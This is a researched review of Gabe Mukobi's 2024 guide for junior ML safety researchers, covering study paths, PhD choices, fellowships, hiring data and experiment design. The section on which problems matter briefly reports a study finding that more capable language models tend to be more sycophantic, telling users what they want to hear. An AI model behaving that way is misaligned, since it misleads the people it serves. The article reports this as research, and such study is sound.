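# Gabe Mukobi's "ML Safety Research Advice": what the 2024 guide tells junior researchers and how well it holds up

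## What the post is, who wrote it and how it was received

*ML Safety Research Advice*, by Gabe M (2024), is a guide for people who want to do machine learning research that might make artificial intelligence safer. Gabriel Mukobi, who signs his forum posts "Gabe M", published it on 23 July 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, and many of its members are interested in AI. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for AI safety researchers, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. The forum entry links to Substack, a newsletter platform. LessWrong lists a reading time of 14 minutes, but the post is almost entirely bullet points and links, and working through the linked material takes much longer. One short list of lectures in the second part takes twelve hours.

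### The field and its vocabulary

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of AI in which developers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules. Large language models (LLMs) are ML systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. Empirical ML safety researchers run experiments on such models to find out how they go wrong and how to prevent it. Theoretical researchers use proof and argument instead, while people in AI governance work on laws, standards and institutions.

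*ML Safety*, a website run by a research community, sorts the field's problems into four groups. Robustness is a system's ability to withstand attacks and rare events. Monitoring means spotting hazards such as a "trojan", a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. Alignment covers hazards inherent in the model, and its research topics include honesty and an aversion to power. Systemic safety covers hazards in the model's wider setting.

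Mukobi also assumes the reader knows how ML researchers publish. They usually post a paper online as a preprint, most often on arXiv, before or without peer review, in which other researchers advise on whether to accept it. Peer review happens mainly at conferences, and the most prestigious are NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Journals matter much less than in other sciences. Conferences also host workshops, which are small events with lighter review where people can present early work and usually still publish it elsewhere later. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which last some months and typically provide a mentor, funding and a research project. Mukobi names two, MATS and SPAR.

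### Six parts of unequal weight

The first part, on careers, only lists five links to other people's guides. The second, "Upskilling", covers courses, coding and mathematics, and the third covers graduate school. Most of Mukobi's own prose is in the fourth part, on the researcher's life, which discusses choosing questions, designing experiments, collaborating, writing, publishing and publicizing the work. The fifth, "Staying Frosty", is about keeping up with new papers.

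The sixth part is instead for organisations that want to hire ML researchers. Mukobi's main point is that finding talent takes dedicated time and money. Ideally, an organisation employs a recruiter who "won't seem totally lost when talking to ML researchers". At the least, it should ask for recommendations, search LinkedIn and write to many candidates directly. Mukobi also suggests looking up relevant papers and contacting the people in the first half of the author list and at its very end. For governments, Mukobi adds that professors who would refuse a full-time or permanent post may well accept a few days a week, or a term of two to four years.

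Jobseekers can also use this part to learn where recruiters look. It includes a frank list of what motivates academic ML researchers: novelty, progress in the field, prestige, citation counts, the thrill of getting papers past reviewers, and the wish to make the world better, which Mukobi calls "unfortunately rare". Mukobi thinks money and credentials motivate them comparatively little. These are one person's impressions of colleagues, and Mukobi acknowledges that incentives vary wildly between people and advises recruiters to ask researchers what motivates them.

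The publishing advice and the hiring advice both include, almost word for word, the same two lines about conferences being social events that nobody attends for the papers. The post looks like a set of working notes that Mukobi tidied up for others. That would explain its range and why some entries give a reason and others only a link.

### The author, and a caveat at the top

Mukobi was near the start of a research career. According to his profile on the funding site Manifund, he studied for a bachelor's and then a master's degree in computer science at Stanford from 2018 to 2024, and led the student group Stanford AI Alignment. According to his home page from around the time of the post, he had founded the group, was a research fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and was an incoming doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Jacob Steinhardt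 and Dawn Song. The page highlights four papers, two of which were then under review at ICML. He led or co-led three of the four, and all three were accepted at NeurIPS 2023 workshops.

This is a respectable record for a master's student, but a short one for someone advising on a whole career. Being early in that career probably helps with the earlier parts of the guide, because Mukobi had just been through the courses, first projects and doctoral applications that readers have ahead of them. Mukobi's profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, under the username GabeM, also mentions helping "a few peers" to pick up ML skills for safety research. Mukobi could only pass on what other people had said about finishing a doctorate, supervising others or running a laboratory.

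Mukobi opens the post with a caveat that other ways of making AI safer, such as governance and strategy, might be more beneficial than ML safety research, and adds in brackets, "I generally think they are." He doesn't argue for this view, but it fits his own work. His home page gives his research focus as technical AI governance, meaning technical research and policy analysis that improve society's capacity to govern advanced AI. He was also one of the 33 people who wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, which came out in the same month as the post.

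The guide teaches technical research, which Mukobi ranks second to governance. That does not make the advice worse, but the guide doesn't explain the ranking to readers who are still choosing between the two careers. Mukobi also argues that technical and governance skills complement each other, so people in governance might use the same advice to build their technical skills.

### Where the advice comes from

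Some of the advice rests on Mukobi's own habits. He reports that AI tools write a significant fraction of his code, and that he abandons most papers after three or four quick passes. These reports are easy to believe, but it is harder to say how well the habits would work for someone else, because he does not report trying the alternatives.

Mukobi attributes other advice to unnamed people. "Someone" estimated how little mathematics deep learning requires. "A friend" without a computer science degree did well in a fellowship by having GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, write most of the code. "A mentor" had a method for becoming first author, and "several people" recommended limiting the number of simultaneous projects. Leaving out names is a normal courtesy in this kind of text, and the anecdotes are among its more memorable parts. But readers can't ask the friend what else helped that summer, or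 find out how many people tried the mentor's method and failed, and Mukobi had no reason to hear from those people.

The guide also links to works that readers can judge for themselves. They include *You and Your Research*, a 1995 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming; *A Survival Guide to a PhD* by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; Lawrence Chan's forum post *Touch reality as soon as possible*; and Adam Gleave's case for more doctorates in AI safety. Three more are by Steinhardt, Mukobi's incoming adviser: the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a public log of doctoral research, and *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, co-written with Zachary Lipton.

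It is not improper for a student to recommend a future adviser, and others rate the essay highly too. Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) builds much of its advice on running experiments around the essay. Still, the three links all lead to one researcher and reflect one outlook on research, so they are not three independent sources.

Readers can check only some of the advice. They can trace the case for testing ideas with little effort back to a full argument. Mukobi also claims that more than 99% of papers will not matter within a few months, but does not say how anyone could have counted them. Karson Elmgren and Ella Guest gave feedback on the text, and Mukobi thanks several unnamed ML safety researchers for earlier discussions. That is more scrutiny than many forum posts get, but much less than peer review.

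### Karma, and what it can show

The post drew little attention. On Mukobi's LessWrong profile, under the name Gabe M, it had 22 points early on and 31 by November 2025.

These points are karma, LessWrong's score for a post, and are not a count of readers. The site adds up votes of different weights, which are explained in a voting guide by jimrandomh and other contributors. An ordinary upvote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth one point from a newcomer, six from a member with 1,000 karma, nine from one with 10,000, and at most 16. Downvotes subtract points. Without downvotes, a score of 31 might come from 31 newcomers casting one ordinary upvote each, or from four established members casting strong votes.

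The votes also don't measure usefulness. LessWrong asks members to upvote what they would like to see more of, and that is often something other than a reference list. Mukobi's most popular post by far is a short story, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, which had 296 points in November 2025. A two-minute post linking to a podcast interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had 63, about twice the score of the research advice. Mukobi's earlier guide for newcomers, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), had 58.

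Other people's research advice is a fairer comparison, and LessWrong collects much of it under the tag *Research Taste*, the site's term for the intuition that guides researchers towards productive questions. When Mukobi's post had a score of 31, the tag page listed 27 posts, 17 of which scored higher. Perez's tips had the highest score, 182. The Alignment Forum's record of the tag shows that Mukobi added his post himself, so its inclusion isn't a sign of esteem. By July 2026 the page no longer listed his post, with no reason given, and the score for Perez's tips had risen to 206.

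Part of that gap may be due to who wrote the posts. Perez is a research scientist at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and wrote from experience of supervising junior researchers. But *How I select alignment research projects*, which Perez published with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni six weeks after the tips, had only 36 points on the same page, hardly more than Mukobi's post. Format, timing and luck evidently matter a great deal too. LessWrong also holds a yearly review of older posts, and a commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* hoped that this review is "better than karma at judging enduring value". The low score is good evidence that few forum members got excited about Mukobi's post, but it is close to worthless as evidence about the quality of the advice.

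### Who passes it on

The post has an audio version in the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that Nonlinear set up to turn forum posts into speech automatically. Inclusion is not a distinction, because on the EA Forum the project narrated every post above what the EA Forum Team, in *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*, called "a fairly low karma threshold". The audio feed LessWrong (Curated & Popular) is more selective. It takes posts that the moderators have picked out or that have reached 125 karma, and it includes Perez's tips.

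A better sign that people use the post is its place on a list from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice. 80,000 Hours and its advisers drew up the list, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (June 2025), from the resources they most commonly recommend. Two of its 67 entries are by Mukobi. *Levelling Up* is among the overviews of the field, and the 2024 post is one of nine pieces of advice from researchers, alongside those by Perez and Karpathy. Another version of the list, *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, also includes both guides.

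This deserves more weight than the karma because the advisers talk to people trying to enter the field and have some idea of what they lack. But 80,000 Hours does not report how often anyone recommends a given item, or whether it helped. Mukobi also thinks well of 80,000 Hours, which produced two of the five career guides in the first part of the post.

There is little other evidence of how the post was received. The link collection *Lots of links* includes the 2022 guide. A student course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devotes its eighth week to doing safety research, and the recommended readings in MAIA's *Research & Careers in Safety* include Steinhardt's essay and pieces by Perez, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, but not Mukobi's post. Course organizers have good reason to recommend the originals, since a digest of other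 people's advice is most useful to someone who does not yet know whom to read.

The post itself has two comments. In the first, a reader thanked Mukobi, quoted the advice to take one or two classes and then do projects with good collaborators or a mentor, and asked how to find such people. Mukobi replied by suggesting universities, fellowships, online forums and local meetups.

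## Preparing: courses, mathematics, mentors and the PhD

Mukobi wants beginners to study the dangers of AI before the technology. The post's "Upskilling" section starts with a course by BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, and the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, before moving on to technical material. Mukobi's reason is that people choose better research questions if they have a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause harm.

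### Twelve hours of lectures

The post's quick introduction consists of seven free videos and texts for readers who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra. Mukobi says how long each one takes.

The first five hours build intuition. Three go to *Essence of linear algebra*, an animated series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown that teaches viewers to picture a matrix as an operation that stretches, rotates or shears space. The other two go to the channel's series on neural networks, which shows why matrices matter in machine learning. Each layer of a basic network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant b and applies a simple non-linear function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). Training adjusts W and b until the outputs are good.

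Backpropagation, the method for working out those adjustments, takes three hours. Half an hour is for material from CS 231N, a Stanford course on computer vision, and the rest is for a video in which Andrej Karpathy writes micrograd, a tiny program that does the calculation automatically. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule from calculus. For example, a model with one weight might predict y = wx, with error L = (y − t)², where t is the right answer. The slope of the error is dL/dw = 2(y − t)x. With w = 2, x = 3 and t = 5, the prediction is 6, the error is 1 and the slope is 6. Subtracting a hundredth of the slope from w gives w = 1.94, and the error falls to about 0.67. Developers of LLMs repeat this step many times, for billions of weights at once.

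The last four hours cover LLMs and the transformer, the network design behind them. An hour-long talk by Karpathy explains how developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then tune it into an assistant. Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer*, also an hour, explains attention, which lets a model draw on other parts of the text. For every token the model computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares each query with all the keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key vector and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. In the final two hours Karpathy codes a small GPT from scratch.

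Someone who has done all this should be able to follow the method of many LLM papers. But the twelve hours leave little time for exercises, and a viewer can finish the videos without writing any code. Mukobi's earlier guide, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, includes the kind of practice that is missing. At its upper levels, the learner completes one to three deep learning projects of 10 to 20 hours each, writes a model such as GPT-2 unaided and checks it against the published weights, and reimplements the main contribution of at least five papers. One deep learning project could take longer than the whole introduction. The introduction also includes nothing on designing an experiment or judging whether a result is due to chance.

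### Classes, replications and mathematics

Mukobi recommends taking one or two proper classes, such as Stanford's CS 224N on natural language processing or fast.ai's practical course, and then doing many manageable research projects with talented collaborators or a mentor who has time to meet. He warns against studying too much, because it is easy to keep taking classes and people learn more practical skills from real projects.

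Replicating published papers is another way to practise. Mukobi advises learners to reproduce only the key results rather than every experiment. The 2022 guide also supports this practice. He had talked to researchers or engineers at most of the organisations doing empirical safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research, and they all told him that being able to implement a recent paper efficiently is a sign of a strong engineering candidate.

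Mukobi's short list of necessary mathematics contains basic probability, partial derivatives and the chain rule, matrix multiplication and inverses, eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and "maybe a couple of decompositions". An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and a decomposition splits a matrix into simpler ones. Mukobi also passes on someone's remark that deep learning requires only the first chapter of a calculus textbook and the first five pages of a linear algebra textbook. That understates even his own list, since few linear algebra textbooks cover eigenvectors in their first five pages.

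Still, the main point is sound for empirical work. Software now computes the derivatives, so people can train networks without doing the calculus by hand. Mukobi adds that authors often put unnecessary mathematics into papers to appease reviewers, and that a chatbot can usually explain the notation from a screenshot. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on linear algebra. In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda calls it by far the most valuable mathematics for ML research and wants learners to understand, for example, why singular value decomposition works. Nanda also warns about sample sizes and what a given set of data can support. The main gap in Mukobi's list is statistics, which experimenters need every week.

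### When to stop studying

The three guides that give a study time differ widely. In *Levelling Up*, Mukobi describes seven levels that take at least 100 to 200 hours each. The total is at least 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Original experiments do not start until the seventh level, after 600 to 1,200 hours. Smaller projects start earlier, though, and Mukobi tells readers to move back and forth between levels.

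Nanda allows at most a month, which a footnote defines as about 200 working hours, for learning the basics. Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they work in sprints of one or two weeks and continue only with those that go well.

*So you want to work on technical AI safety* (June 2024), by gw, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Timaeus, recommends the shortest preparation. In gw's view, three to six months of pure study is usually inefficient, and a reader could start on some problems within half an hour. Readers who can't program must learn that first. The guide then advises implementing a paper with a walkthrough, implementing another without one, and trying an open problem that looks like a weekend's work. Readers publish their code and results and use them to apply for fellowships, grants and jobs. They will find out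 what they don't know as they work.

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Nanda assumes that readers know basic Python and introductory ML, which take up two of Mukobi's levels. Without those two, Mukobi's path to original work takes 400 to 800 hours, still two to four times as long as Nanda's. Nanda also writes for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, where experiments are quick and need little computing power. A month may be too short in areas where a single experiment takes weeks. Before entering the field, gw had earned a doctorate in combinatorics and worked for a couple of years as a software engineer, so "start now" was easier advice for gw to follow.

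Mukobi wrote the ladder before he had worked as a research engineer, and he said he had not done everything on it. His 2024 warning about too much study is closer to the advice of the other two authors, who have both worked in research teams. For someone who can already program, the ladder is probably more useful as a checklist of gaps than as a timetable.

### Whether coding skill still counts

Mukobi predicted that ML engineering skills would become less relevant as AI systems got better at writing code. His evidence was a friend who got into the 2023 MATS fellowship because of "good AI risk takes" and relied on GPT-4 for code. Mukobi added that knowledge of deep learning still helps in deciding which experiments to run.

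In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Some teams at leading AI companies told him that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving to agents that build entire features. But senior engineers got far more out of these tools than juniors. They noticed and corrected bad designs by the AI, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and the tools have improved since.

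Studies of ordinary software developers weakly support the same conclusion. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a small study, all the senior developers rated their confidence in judging AI-written code at 3 or more out of 5, while the juniors' ratings ranged from 2 to 5. The seniors gave AI small tasks whose results they could review. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, but these figures don't measure how well engineers used the tool.

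Using AI may also affect how much beginners learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both studies, people who asked for explanations did better than those who had the AI do the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some of the difference may arise because keener learners were more likely to ask for explanations. Asking takes little effort, though, and beginners should probably do it anyway.

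The friend's success seems less odd given MATS's own records. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) compares applicants' scores on a standard coding test with their later outcomes. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

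These correlations come from only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, all of whom had already passed a selection in which the test played a part. If nearly everyone in a group codes well enough, differences in coding will not predict much. The result therefore suggests that other abilities matter more above some threshold, which fits the friend's case, but it does not show that a fellow could manage without coding.

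Coding skill also still matters for getting hired. gw advises applicants to practise interview puzzles on LeetCode until they can reliably solve the medium ones in about 30 minutes, while conceding that such tests don't reflect daily work. Nanda reports that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons for turning down otherwise promising researchers, and expects AI to take over quick experimental code long before it takes over work on large, complex codebases. Mukobi's prediction has held up for writing code, but judging code has become more valuable, and that is hard to learn without having written some.

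### Mentors, fellowships and first jobs

When a reader asked how to find collaborators, Mukobi recommended joining fellowships and local groups and also approaching people directly. Students can ask classmates or graduate students with similar interests. Others can post online about their research interests or write to people who have done so.

Nanda gives more specific advice about writing to strangers. Famous researchers get too many requests, so he suggests contacting a paper's first author, who is usually more junior and has more time. He recommends asking for something small, such as a conversation about the paper, and ideally linking to work that builds on it. He tells people who ask him for mentorship to apply to MATS.

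MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, during its ten-week autumn 2026 programme. MATS says it now runs three cohorts a year and that applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December.

Fellowships are hard to get into. Weronika Zurek's review of the published evidence, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%, a figure from Zurek's own unpublished research. MATS, the best-documented programme, is less selective. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) records 2,203 applications and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026. Of the 1,683 people who ticked the empirical track, 107 (6.4%) got an offer.

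Even so, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026, and there are few advertised jobs for them. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count covers a single day and only organisations with a public job feed, and most of the remaining titles did not indicate seniority.

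The outlook is less bleak for those who get into a leading fellowship. According to MATS, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. MATS picks strong applicants and has a good reputation with employers, so other programmes may well place a smaller share. The two figures are also compatible if organisations fill many junior posts without advertising them.

That makes Mukobi's advice to employers useful to applicants. Besides the searches through LinkedIn and author lists, he tells organisations to ask the staff of AI safety research programmes for their graduates and for promising candidates who did not get a place. He also tells them to ask safety-minded professors which students are looking for work, and to ask trusted people for referrals. He points them to university groups, community hubs such as Constellation, and the signatories of two open letters, one on the risk of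 extinction from AI and the other calling for a pause in development. He also suggests approaching people who aren't looking for a job yet.

Almost all of these routes depend on somebody knowing the candidate. In Teichman's interviews for MATS, employers said they learned more from having worked directly with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to general academic praise because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS (2026) also found in selection data that references from AI safety organisations counted for more than any other kind. An applicant who narrowly misses a fellowship should therefore ask its staff for feedback and for introductions elsewhere. Zurek proposes that programmes share such near-misses more regularly, so applicants shouldn't assume that they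 already do.

### The PhD

Mukobi sets three conditions for graduate school: a good career reason (which can include the credential), an adviser one gets along well with, and a solid idea of what to research. Without them, he thinks, anyone able to get into an ML programme will probably waste a lot of time there compared with working in a job they could have had instead. He also mentions shorter options. A student can take a master's degree, in some cases online, or leave a doctoral programme early with a master's. A doctorate in Britain or the EU takes about three to four years, compared with four to six in the United States, but may require a master's first.

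Adam Gleave is more favourable to the PhD in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), but only for people who want to become research leads, coming up with their own agendas and eventually supervising others. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced adviser can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising. A doctoral student hears these judgements every week and learns to predict them. Independent researchers usually have no such mentor, and engineers in companies mostly carry out other people's ideas. Gleave does not recommend a doctorate for most roles, and thinks a strong team teaches engineering faster than a PhD does.

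Commenters objected that many programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing. Gleave agreed that students should avoid advisers who teach this way, but said a doctorate reliably instils habits he often finds missing in AI safety work, such as comparing a method with a baseline and reporting confidence intervals.

The harder objection to a PhD is the time it takes. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which makes that path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) within five. He argues that someone with ten years to go would still have five left to contribute. A commenter objected that AI expected "within ten years" might also arrive next year. Another answered that a doctorate could still be worth it if it made someone's research, say, three times better.

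Whether the commenter's threefold gain makes up for the years spent on a doctorate depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose that the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant, with even odds that it arrives within h years, and that only research done before then counts. The chance that a five-year doctorate ends before then is 0.5^(5/h). Because the yearly chance is constant, a student who graduates in time can expect as many useful years as they could at the start. If the doctoral years produce nothing, later research must be 2^(5/h) times as valuable as it would be without the doctorate. That factor is 1.4 for h = 10 and 3.2 for h = 3. On these assumptions, a threefold gain is enough if h is more than about three years. Doctoral students also do research, so the required gain is smaller, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for the threefold gain.

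*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, adds that academics have too little computing power for some important work and often wait months for feedback, and that their mental health suffers as a result. It still calls a doctorate reasonable for people who have tried and failed to get into safety organisations, and in 2026 that is a lot of people. Mukobi compared the doctorate with the jobs a good applicant could get instead. With so few entry-level openings, that comparison now favours the doctorate more than it did in 2024.

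His third condition may be too strict. Gleave thinks it is fine to spend the first year or so on other people's ideas, even outside safety, while learning how to carry out a project. Lewis Hammond, a doctoral student when he published *How to do a PhD in AI safety* (January 2025), writes for people who have already decided to do one, and leaves the question of whether to do so to Gleave and 80,000 Hours. He advises them to set aside at least a day to draft a research agenda different from their supervisor's, and to keep revising it. A student could write that agenda after starting the PhD. Hammond also recommends having one main project and one side project at a time, reviewing progress every three to six months, and not mistaking more papers for more important work.

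These authors agree most on the importance of the adviser. Nanda, who has no doctorate and is sceptical of them, thinks that differences between individual supervisors matter more than the difference between university and industry, and recommends talking privately to a supervisor's current students. Nanda also recommends that students consider every six months whether to leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) points out that applying takes relatively little effort and commits nobody to a PhD, and that an offer is useful for someone with no immediate plans. Many deadlines that year fell on 15 December.

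## Choosing a project and running experiments

Mukobi thinks anyone who works on what is popular now is already too late. He tells researchers to consider which shifts in AI they expect and to choose work that will still be relevant afterwards. He guesses that planning 6 to 12 months ahead is about right, though he isn't sure.

Forecasting is hard, but researchers can be early without it by experimenting with new models. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez encourages collaborators to play with every new model generation or ability when it arrives, because nobody has done the easy experiments yet. In September 2025, all the leading models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but Nanda still thought that interpretability researchers were neglecting them.

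Perez sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a method, and sometimes follows a promising result and works out later what it is good for. He warns that junior researchers will probably do worse with the second approach unless a mentor can tell them whether the direction makes sense.

### Research taste

Mukobi advises researchers not to change their minds much when people dislike their idea, since good ideas can be unpopular. They should also discount praise, which may only reflect hype or a crowded topic. But bad ideas are unpopular too, and beginners can't easily tell good ideas from bad ones. Nanda observes in *My Research Process*, a 2025 series of posts, that people generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are any good. A beginner should probably ignore whether people like the idea, but write down their objections and test them.

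In Nanda's view, research taste guides every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to pursue and which experiment would convince a sceptic. People learn it slowly because, although they may find out within a day whether an experiment was well designed, they can wait months to learn whether the idea was worthwhile. To learn more from other people's experience, Nanda suggests that researchers predict a mentor's answer before asking a question, then ask about any difference.

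Mukobi suggests a similar exercise for people without a mentor. They read a paper on OpenReview, a site that publishes conference reviews, predict the reviewers' criticisms rather than their scores, and then compare their predictions with the reviews. The exercise gives feedback the same day and can expose weak assumptions the reader missed. But it teaches people to predict reviewers, who are unreliable and mostly don't judge whether a paper makes AI safer. Mukobi knows this, and hopes people who understand what excites reviewers will learn to filter out the hype.

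### Reading papers

Mukobi reads papers in passes, starting with the title and moving on to the abstract, the first figure, all the figures, the introduction and conclusion, and finally selected sections. After each pass he asks whether he understands the claims, whether the evidence is sufficient, what would follow, and whether to continue. He aims to get the useful insights within 10 to 15 minutes and usually skips the related work section. He recommends skimming at least one new paper a day.

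This is a good way to find out what a paper is about. Readers can't use it to answer his second question, because a few figures rarely show whether a paper compares its method with a fair alternative. He also suggests concentrating on papers with good engagement or intriguing titles and diagrams, which will lead readers to the fashionable topics he warns against.

Perez also skims most papers, but *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends reading a directly relevant one from start to finish, perhaps with the appendix. He generally values running experiments more than reading. In the later interview, he says the value of reading depends on the topic, since there is a lot of useful earlier work on robustness against attacks and much less in some other areas. He suggests some quick reading before starting in a new area to find out how much useful earlier work it has.

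### Which problems matter

These habits help someone choose a project that other researchers will respect. Mukobi says much less about which safety problems matter. He recommends learning about threat models and otherwise leaves readers to decide.

Ten days later he was the last of four authors on a post that addresses this. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away as models become more capable. They gave each of dozens of open language models a capabilities score, a weighted average of its results on general tests, with more weight on the tests that best distinguished the models. Then they measured how closely the results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

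About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability, including tests of truthfulness and of agreement with human preferences. Correlations were fairly low for bias and for robustness against attacks that adapt to the model. They were negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for withholding knowledge useful for weapons, so more capable models tended to do worse on these. The authors would leave the highly correlated problems to people working on capabilities.

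A commenter, shash42, objected that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlations could reflect past training practice. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show anything intrinsic about a benchmark, and thought the method makes most sense for models trained with the same techniques. The correlations also change over time. Truthfulness had been less closely correlated with capability in weaker models, and the authors expected a similar change for sycophancy.

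A correlation also can't show how much harm a problem would do. A problem may cause a disaster before more capable models fix it, and one that persists may be trivial. adamk and colleagues found that intuitive arguments from alignment theory poorly predicted the correlations they measured, but researchers still need such arguments to judge what would be dangerous. It makes sense to start with a threat model and then check whether ordinary progress is already solving the problem.

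Nanda's later method, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, turns such a judgement into a project. He asks what it would take for advanced AI to go well, picks a goal such as making models believe they are not being tested, and finds a task researchers can measure today as a stand-in for that goal. *The Sweet Lesson* adds the criterion that solutions should improve with more computing power. For example, a longer debate between AI assistants should leave people more confident that the assistants are being honest.

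Every few months, Mukobi listens to Hamming's *You and Your Research*, the classic talk on choosing problems. Hamming asked colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, so time travel didn't count. Mukobi likes the talk because its advice sounds mundane and few people have the discipline to follow it. However, Hamming drew on the careers of great scientists and could say little about people with the same habits who achieved nothing.

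### The riskiest part first

Once a researcher has a project, Mukobi recommends testing whether it can work with as little effort as possible, and refers readers to Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) for the order of the steps. Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Most people do the easy parts first, and that work is wasted if the hard part proves impossible.

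In an invented example, a project has two steps, and both must succeed. Step A takes 1 day and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B takes 4 days and succeeds 30% of the time. If a step fails, the researcher finds out at the end of it and drops the project.

- Starting with A costs 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 days on average.
- Starting with B costs 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3 days on average.

B should come first, although it is longer and harder. In general, the researcher should start with the step that has the higher chance of failure per day, (1 − p)/t, where p is the step's probability of success and t is the number of days it takes. This is 0.1 for A and 0.175 for B.

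Reordering saves only 0.3 days here. Steinhardt expects a larger gain from "de-risking", which means looking for a quick way to check whether a step is feasible before carrying it out. Suppose a half-day pilot could show for certain whether B will work. In 70% of cases, the researcher would stop there. In the other 30%, B is certain to work, so the researcher does A first and the remaining work takes 4.6 days. The average total is 0.5 + 0.3 × 4.6, or about 1.9 days. No real pilot is that reliable, but even a fairly poor one can save more time than a perfect ordering.

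Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. Other changes also contributed to the improvement, and he concedes that nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

A commenter on Perez's tips doubted that the method suits deep learning, arguing that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to show that an abstract idea in the field is false, and that one failed attempt teaches little that applies elsewhere. The commenter preferred to try many distinct approaches quickly until one produces a deep insight. The reply was that speed does help, but LLM researchers should rarely get stuck for long because there are many easy questions elsewhere.

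Steinhardt recognized part of this problem. In the essay, he points out that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, and he advises asking why it failed before trying a variation. In deep learning the reason is often unclear, so the objection is partly right. The arithmetic still works for practical steps, such as checking whether a dataset is usable.

### From the first slide to the lab notebook

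Mukobi tells researchers to make a slideshow of the paper's story as soon as possible, covering the motivation, the main results and their implications. Since there are no results yet, they draw fake plots. This makes them decide what each experiment should show, and gives possible collaborators something to react to. Researchers may become attached to the story, so an easy precaution is to draw a second fake plot showing what the data would look like if the idea were wrong.

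Mukobi wants researchers to pose a pointed question before each run and design an experiment to answer it, rather than run experiments just because they can. He also wants them to preregister, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data, but he doesn't explain how. For a small project, a dated note would be enough if it states the prediction, the measure and the result that would count against the idea.

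Mukobi suggests keeping a lab notebook that records the day's priorities, the hypotheses, what was done and why, the results and what they mean. The reasons are the most valuable entries, because code and output files usually preserve the rest. He gives Steinhardt's public log as an example, but notes that even it mostly lists what Steinhardt did.

Mukobi is wary of having many collaborators with strong opinions, because their conflicting ideas can ruin a paper. He thinks one person should set the direction, or two if they think alike. Extra engineers can speed up the work, but too many make the code hard to follow and the team hard to manage. He passes on advice to lead one or two projects at a time and help with at most a couple more.

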